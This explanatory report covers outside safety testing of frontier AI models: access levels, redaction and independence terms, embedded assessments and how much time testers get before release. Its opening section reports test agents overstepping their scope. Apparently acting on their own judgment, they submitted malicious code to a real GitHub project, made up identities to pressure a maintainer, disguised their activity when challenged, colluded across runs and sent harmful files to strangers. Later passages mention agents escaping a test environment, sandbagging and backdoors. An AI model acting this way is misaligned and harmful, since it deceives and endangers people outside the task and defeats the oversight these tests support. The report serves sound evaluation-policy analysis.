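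That July the institute compared a new range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could use the open internet, as a human attacker could, and the institute had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

### Agents that acted against real people

On the morning of 28 July, the UK institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The institute stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported.

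AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. About one in five Mythos 5 runs included such an action, compared with one in 35 for Sol and none for the other five models. But these cases weren't independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reports that Sol reused access tokens another agent had left behind.

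The most serious actions came from a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its malicious code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

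The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had failed narrowly, and only because people were vigilant. Those people hadn't agreed to take part in a government test.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it to reach strangers. Nobody had told them not to, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the institute's technical report. The institute had assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need such an instruction. None of the agents escaped from their sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems.

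Some agents also had a faulty prompt, which led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This could explain why they looked elsewhere, but agents with the correct prompt did the same. The institute couldn't establish when the agents realised they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought it was part of a fictional exercise. If a model took the maintainer for a character in a simulation, it was less deceptive than its behaviour suggests, but the maintainer was in just as much danger.

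Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the institute blamed much of the incident on its own decisions. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, and helped the institute remove what the agents had left behind.

### Changing the tests

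The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security.

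The institute said it had made the three changes it promised. It tightened control over internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Such monitoring might have stopped the agents much earlier, since their unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised the alarm. The institute also reassessed how it designs tests, including checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way.

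Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents it from deceiving a stranger on GitHub, but also from downloading the tools a real attacker would use, so the test may understate what it can do. The institute hopes to keep most of the realism by allowing only some connections. It already used such controls in its other evaluations, and it admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open access in this one quickly enough as models improved.

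In October, AISI (2026) followed up by investigating why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic ran its own investigation. The institute treats the model's conduct as one of the causes, but insists that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard, because staff run these tests to find out what a model will do and so can't rely on its good behaviour to keep other people safe.

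The incident also shows that a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release. Customers get the model with filters that block much of its help with hacking. The testers had removed those filters, given the model a hacking goal and connected it to the internet. Each decision had a good reason, but together they gave a capable agent a goal that could lead it to attack someone outside the test, and the means to do so. The institute says such settings were common practice in frontier evaluations.

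Irregular, one of OpenAI's private outside testers, had similar trouble during a hacking evaluation on 29 July, the day after the UK institute raised its alarm. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI then decided to review its procedures for outside tests. It planned to focus on higher-risk evaluations and to examine testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

In October 2026, agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. The test evaluated the models' alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, so strict controls that applied only to hacking tests would not have covered it.

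## What outside testers may see and publish

Outside testers who can only send a model requests and read the replies often struggle to explain a result. If the model gives a poor answer about growing a virus, it may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or it may be underperforming on purpose. Testers need deeper access to tell these explanations apart, and the public learns the answer only if testers are free to publish it. Before release, the developer controls the access and has considerable influence over what testers publish.

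### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read outputs but can't see the model's internal workings. Grey-box access adds a partial view of those workings and the ability to train the model further. White-box access lets testers see and change everything inside the model.

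Even black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. A developer can supply checkpoints and helpful-only versions, let testers switch off the filters, and show them the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Without such access, testers can mistake a refusal or a blocked answer for a lack of ability. The chain of thought can also show that a model with a poor score understood the task and deliberately underperformed, if the written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour.

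Black-box testers see only how a model responds to the inputs they try, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Black-box testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes a model misbehave, so testers who never enter the trigger won't see that misbehavior.

Testers with grey-box access may see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These can reveal rare answers that repeated sampling could miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.905), while a tester who can read the probabilities finds the 0.1% after asking once. The method works best for short answers. A model can word a long answer in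 many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of how often the model would reveal the same information.

Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the worst the model could do. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4, so its reassuring finding did not show what a little extra training would have changed. This gap matters most when customers can fine-tune the product themselves or download the model.

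Under Charnock and Tlaie's definition, grey-box testers can also see how the filters respond to each prompt and answer, much as the private organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra could. A black-box tester whose attack fails at the last of four stages may abandon it without knowing that it had passed the first three.

With white-box access, testers can read all the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes a prompt. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal value would alter the output. An attacker can use these to calculate, instead of guessing, which change would bring the model closer to a harmful answer. Testers can also train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, to detect signs of lying or deliberate underperformance. These methods can expose dangerous behaviour that testers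 would miss by looking only at inputs and outputs.

The evidence for white-box testing comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model. The methods will probably carry over, because closed models are built in broadly similar ways, but nobody had shown how much the methods would add to a test of Claude or GPT. White-box results also need interpretation, because a probe that appears to detect lying may respond instead to something that accompanies lying in the training examples, such as fictional dialogue.

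### What testers need to know about the model

A developer can also help testers by telling them about the model. Charnock and colleagues identify four useful subjects: training data, how the company deploys the model, the results of its own evaluations, and its safeguards.

If testers know which topics the company removed from the training data, they can check whether the removal worked. They could decide where to look first if they also had an estimate of how much dual-use material got through the filters in each language. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than basic information of this kind.

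Information about deployment includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. A tester who has read it can tell whether a model didn't answer a question because it lacked the information or because its instructions ruled out the subject. Testers also benefit from knowing about the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, because better scaffolding can considerably improve an unchanged model's performance.

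A company's internal test results help outside testers interpret their own. At the low end of disclosure, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. This didn't tell METR how close a result came to a worrying level, or how hard OpenAI's staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities. With full transcripts, an evaluator could see whether a low score reflected a real limit, a broken tool or half-hearted prompting. Evaluators could also notice when a company had reported only results with safeguards switched on, which make a model look safer than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak.

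OpenAI and Anthropic have shared information about safeguards more freely. They gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their filters, along with details including how the filters worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they gave particular prompts. The institutes used these to find the vulnerabilities that led to the 2025 repairs.

Testers who lack one resource can partly make up for it with another. Log-probabilities, for instance, reduce the number of runs a test needs, which helps when time is short. But a complete description of the training data wouldn't let a black-box tester find a well-hidden backdoor, and a tester with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

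### The three proposed access levels

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three access levels, matched to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

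| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with chain of thought and removable filters | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | All activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics, included dual-use topics, subjects of safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents and selection methods |
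| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Run-time settings and non-public tool configurations | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal results | Statements about the company's evaluations | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
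| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

They consider AL2 clearly within reach of the frontier companies. Developers had already given some outsiders several parts of it at some point, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which shows that each of those parts is feasible. A company may still find it harder to provide all of AL2 at once under launch pressure.

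METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a useful test of the scheme, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. METR tested the companies' best internal models through an API and could read their reasoning, which corresponds to the model access in AL1. The companies also answered METR's long questionnaire on the models' abilities, the companies' internal use of AI and how they monitored it. This information was closer to AL3, the only level that covers a company's rules for its own staff. The assessment window was four weeks, roughly the minimum for AL1.

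No single level describes that evaluation. METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 is just as hard to classify, because it lasted half as long as AL1 requires but included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may provide different levels for different kinds of access. A system card would therefore be more informative if it listed the model access, information and time separately instead of giving a single level such as "AL2".

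### Who pays and who chooses the questions

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR's *Updates* record that donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This funding makes it much easier for METR to turn down work on bad terms.

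Donations can also create a conflict of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies themselves. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control. But a donor who owns shares in a developer may still prefer favorable findings about it, and an evaluator may know this without being told. Publishing the percentages at least lets readers take this into account.

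Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves much more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, but the team that does the evaluations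 may depend on them heavily.

Independent evaluators write their own test questions, but the developer influences which questions are worth asking by choosing the evaluator, the model version and the timing. Rumman Chowdhury argued at a workshop summarised by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, that companies' control over their own tests can bias the results and make them harder to apply elsewhere. One-off assessments also create a selection problem because a developer may be keener to invite outsiders when it expects them to approve.

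Critical evaluators also risk losing their access. A developer can retaliate by choosing another evaluator for its next model, which outsiders would find hard to detect. METR's experience is mildly encouraging. It reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it far more access. But METR has much more protection than a small firm with one large customer, because it is probably the best-known organisation in the field and dropping it would attract attention.

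### Confidentiality, review and redaction

Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model, and must then keep secrets from their own colleagues as well as the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when the evaluation will take place or which company made it, and they discuss the model only by codename. This protects the developer but also means that fewer colleagues can catch mistakes in the analysis.

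After the test, the developer typically reviews the evaluator's draft. This lets the developer correct factual errors and stop the evaluator from publishing a working attack, but it could also let the developer remove something merely embarrassing. How much it can withhold depends on the terms. A redaction right lets it remove particular passages, while a veto, sometimes called an exit clause, lets it block the findings altogether, perhaps leaving only a statement that an assessment took place. Readers may take that statement as a sign that the company passed, in which case publishing nothing might have been better.

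In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Another source said the two sides find it hard to agree because the facts a company considers its most valuable property may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. One example is how fast a developer's models are speeding up its own research.

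A partial remedy is to let the evaluator disclose the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR on this rather than the companies. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers narrowly defined redaction rights. They also recommend that evaluators keep control of the text and explain whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

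### The AEF-1 minimum conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms for their work. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its main condition on access, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Black-box access could be enough to test whether a product refuses ordinary harmful requests, but an evaluator would need more access to conclude that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities.

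AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive the following, where it is relevant to a trustworthy result:

- the system prompt;
- information about the training process and data;
- the developer's existing evaluation results;
- known vulnerabilities in the system.

The Forum adds that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with this requirement, which is why its donors' employers are public.

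In 2026 the Forum set out further minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. These evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse any payment that depends on the outcome. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture looks hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties, unless "significant" is defined narrowly.

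These conditions constrain evaluators more than developers. An evaluator can publish a conflict-of-interest policy, but it needs the developer to grant access to a model. If the developer offers too little access, the evaluator can refuse the work or accept it and describe the limits. Refusing puts pressure on the developer only if other evaluators also refuse, which is the main argument for a common minimum.

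### Researchers whom nobody invited

After a model's release, people who have no agreement with the developer can look for problems that earlier tests missed. They risk breaking the terms of service, since testing safeguards involves asking for things the terms forbid. The developer could close their accounts or sue them.

Security researchers have faced the same problem for years, and many software companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations treat such research as authorised if it follows their published policy. Longpre and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2024, which Charnock and colleagues summarise. Its legal part protects researchers from lawsuits, and its technical part protects them from losing their accounts. Researchers need the technical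 part because a company can suspend an account automatically, long before anyone considers a lawsuit.

Companies that offer a safe harbour have to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. They can do this by setting rules in advance, such as requiring researchers to report what they find and not to harm other users. Evaluators with a contract also need protection, because they might otherwise narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of being sued. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest writing a safe harbour into the agreement and preserving any whistleblowing rights that the law provides.

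### Why developers set limits

Developers' most serious concern is theft. Someone who obtained a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without any safeguards. Giving testers deeper access makes theft easier. Researchers have used log-probabilities alone to work out details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients could help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. A malicious tester could also misuse a helpful-only version directly, for instance to plan a computer attack.

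Even a well-intentioned evaluator can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers first stole a key to public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that an evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target.

Leaks can happen without an attack. An evaluator who has spent a month at one company will remember how its engineers solve problems, and may unintentionally pass some of this on to another company. Courts can also force companies to disclose findings. After a breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues observe that this could discourage careful companies from taking part, because an outside assessment creates documents that might be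 used against them, and they can avoid creating those documents by refusing to be assessed.

Outside testing also takes staff time, because the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions, check documents for secrets and supervise the testers. The engineers who understand a new model best are likely to be busiest just before its release.

The proposed remedies mostly come from other industries:

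- For theft, a developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers run grey-box or white-box methods through a restricted API. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where neither side can see the other's secrets, could go further, but they remain cumbersome and slow for large models.
- For leaks, companies can use accounts that expire, logs of everything a tester does, and limits on what leaves the building. In patent cases, lawyers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and take no copies away.
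- For staff time, standard contracts and a single contact person avoid negotiating each assessment from scratch.

Some of these measures can damage an assessment. If a company employee watches an evaluator's every step, the evaluator may hesitate to follow an unexpected lead, and staff may speak less openly to her. A cooling-off period, which stops evaluators from joining a competitor for a time after the assessment, interferes less with the work. US law already imposes a one-year restriction on certain senior bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave for a rival the next day. This weakens the case for withholding information from outsiders when hundreds of employees can see it, although each extra person still adds some risk.

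### Embedded assessments

The access levels concern what a tester can learn about a model. An embedded assessment also covers the company developing it, and the evaluators usually work in that company's offices. They can check whether staff follow a written policy, or whether a monitoring system that seems sound in its documentation works on the company's real traffic. This can also be more secure than remote testing, because the evaluators use company computers and the sensitive material never leaves the premises.

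| Assessment | People and duration | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security for internal AI agents | METR published an account; sensitive details could be redacted |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team for six days on site | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Detailed report; OpenAI could redact non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
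| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, continuing | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four organisations | Agreed separately with each | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

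The exercise in March was a pilot, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR judged that some of the weaknesses its employee found would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that a remote tester would have missed them. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern if the company had declined to act.

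METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, went to OpenAI under much greater pressure. They were there to investigate the behaviour of internal models that had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI originally planned for two days on site, but agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, after the evaluators found limitations in the data. The extra visits clearly improved the work, because the evaluators got clarifications and a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

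Under the access levels, an evaluator who can't query the model falls below AL1, but the team could examine records of real behaviour that no API would have provided. An embedded assessment can therefore be deep in some respects and shallow in others, and readers can't tell which from the label alone. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research completed a broader exercise at OpenAI. They spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring and, as at Anthropic, found new vulnerabilities.

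### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's access would become ongoing. METR's team of six received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei had promised evaluators permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

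The redaction terms are the most contentious part. Amodei proposed letting a developer remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover much of what happens inside an AI company.

Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which showed how such a right works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the four categories Amodei had named. The company said it was removing details that could help other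 AI developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Readers can reasonably rely on a trusted evaluator's summary of clear evidence, but redactions do more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because readers can't examine it and reach their own view.

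Anthropic's reason is nevertheless hard to dismiss. If AI is accelerating the company's research, a full explanation of how could help every competitor do the same, which might increase the danger that METR was there to assess. The redaction right also did not prevent public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, a statement that a company with full editorial control would have been tempted to remove.

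OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes work divided among four organisations. Apollo Research and METR evaluate models' capabilities and behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside a model. Together they can cover more ground than one evaluator, and a disagreement between two of them would be informative. But each works within an agreed scope, so two organisations could both miss a problem that falls partly within each of their assessments. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a security hole, but a report that appears a month after launch can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

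Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than these early assessments had. They want evaluators to be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A developer should grant any further access evaluators request or give them a specific reason for refusing. A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board or a similar body. At present, if a company doesn't act on an evaluator's private warning, the evaluator can try to create pressure by publishing, but redactions may remove the details that would make the warning persuasive.

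Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. US regulators also keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Those officials have a legal right to be there, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Embedded inspectors can grow too close to the people they see every day. Nuclear regulators deal with this partly by rotating inspectors, but few people are qualified to assess frontier AI, and each newcomer has to learn a company's systems. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' non-embedded colleagues could review the findings instead.

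Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face has an interest in the question, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. The shortage of experts may also make it harder for the companies to protect their secrets. Reuters' sources said that the developers had discussed preventing evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule would have to apply to individual staff, who then couldn't discuss much of what they had seen with each other.

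## How much time outside testers get

According to figures disclosed by developers or testers, independent evaluators and government institutes have usually had between three working days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release. Recruited experts have sometimes had longer. The UK institute had no pre-release time with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The length of the window limits which tests are possible, because even an evaluator with generous access can't design, debug and run a new experiment in a few days.

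### The record since GPT-4

Much of the record comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who had an AI model search for published figures and then spot-checked and corrected them. The list covers only models with disclosed testing durations, so it may not represent the industry.

The figures for two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, come from newspapers. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) recounts what the Financial Times was told about GPT-4, and the Sun Journal carried the Washington Post's investigation of GPT-4o. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test its most recent model before release.

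In the table, "documented" means the developer or tester published the figure, and "reported" means journalists got it from unnamed sources.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Staff and outsiders | About six months | – | Reported | JikGuard |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About ten weeks before launch | Successive snapshots | Inferred from dates | miclchen |
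| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's staff (internal) | One week | Planned launch version | Reported, confirmed by an OpenAI representative | Sun Journal |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | Documented | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | – | Documented | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Documented | miclchen |
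| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Documented | OpenAI, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | – | Documented | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Checkpoints, from four weeks before release | Documented | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK institute) | Documented | miclchen |
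| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Checkpoint | Documented | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | – | Documented | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | – | Documented | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Documented | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | Documented | Anthropic's system card |
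| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None | None | Reported | Ticong |

The time between a tester's first access to a model and its release can overstate how long the test lasted. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. That is nine days from access to release, but METR had six. For o3, OpenAI said METR had 15 days, while METR said it had three weeks. Both figures would be right if OpenAI was counting working days.

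METR's work on OpenAI's models gives the clearest comparison over time because the tester and the developer stay the same. METR had six days to test o1-preview, seven for GPT-4.5, about 15 for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Among Anthropic's models, the UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1, though the table has no figures for the Claude models in between.

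Testers do not always disclose how long they had access, even in their own reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had supplied, including the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, but did not say how many days it had them.

### GPT-4o's single week

Statements about "testing time" often confuse the developer's own tests with those of outsiders, and the time for each differed greatly for GPT-4o. Recruited experts had snapshots of the model from early March 2024, more than two months before the launch on 13 May. OpenAI's staff compressed their internal tests for catastrophic risk, the first big trial of the company's new Preparedness Framework, into one week.

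Three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had done dry runs in the weeks before. It had also arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

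The fallback was sensible because it let the company keep its date without ignoring a bad result. But it could only work if a bad result showed up within the week. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also had to work fast, and the team had warned the group that its time would be limited. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

### The Financial Times report

Nine months later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI's testers had less time than ever. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, told the newspaper that they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, when they would normally have expected several months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months.

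One person who was testing o3 at the time said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, reports that the money and staff for reducing risks had shrunk along with the time.

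The sources also complained about what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to fine-tuning models on custom data to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biology result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee added that it was bad practice to test checkpoints while the company was still changing the model.

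Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It pointed out there was no agreed standard for tests such as fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

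### How far OpenAI's reply answers

Automation partly addresses the complaint about time, because programs can now cover in days what once took people weeks. But people still have to work out what to look for. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its capabilities, and faster tools wouldn't necessarily have shortened the time they spent thinking. OpenAI's own automation also does little for outside testers, who are there to apply their own methods.

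The claim about checkpoints is plausible for late checkpoints, but testers who never see the final model cannot verify it. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini partly supports the claim. Outside assessors got the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, though the card's METR results came from the early checkpoints. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, so practice on this point improved.

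The reply is weak on fine-tuning, because the absence of a common standard doesn't explain why OpenAI had not done tests it had promised. Later in 2025, it did fine-tune a model to bring out dangerous abilities, as part of its work on the downloadable gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing that work and recommending changes, some of which the company adopted. The assessors did not repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the large developers could run them.

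The Financial Times' comparison also has weaknesses. It sets the long testing period for GPT-4, an unusual model, against the shortest periods testers reported for o3. METR's documented access to o3 lasted at least 15 days, about twice as long as its access to GPT-4.5 two months earlier. The testers who reported having less than a week may well have been right about their own work, but the fall "from months to days" is the difference between GPT-4 and o3, not a steady decline.

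METR still found its time testing o3 short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tried only simple agent scaffolds and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

### Why competition shortens testing

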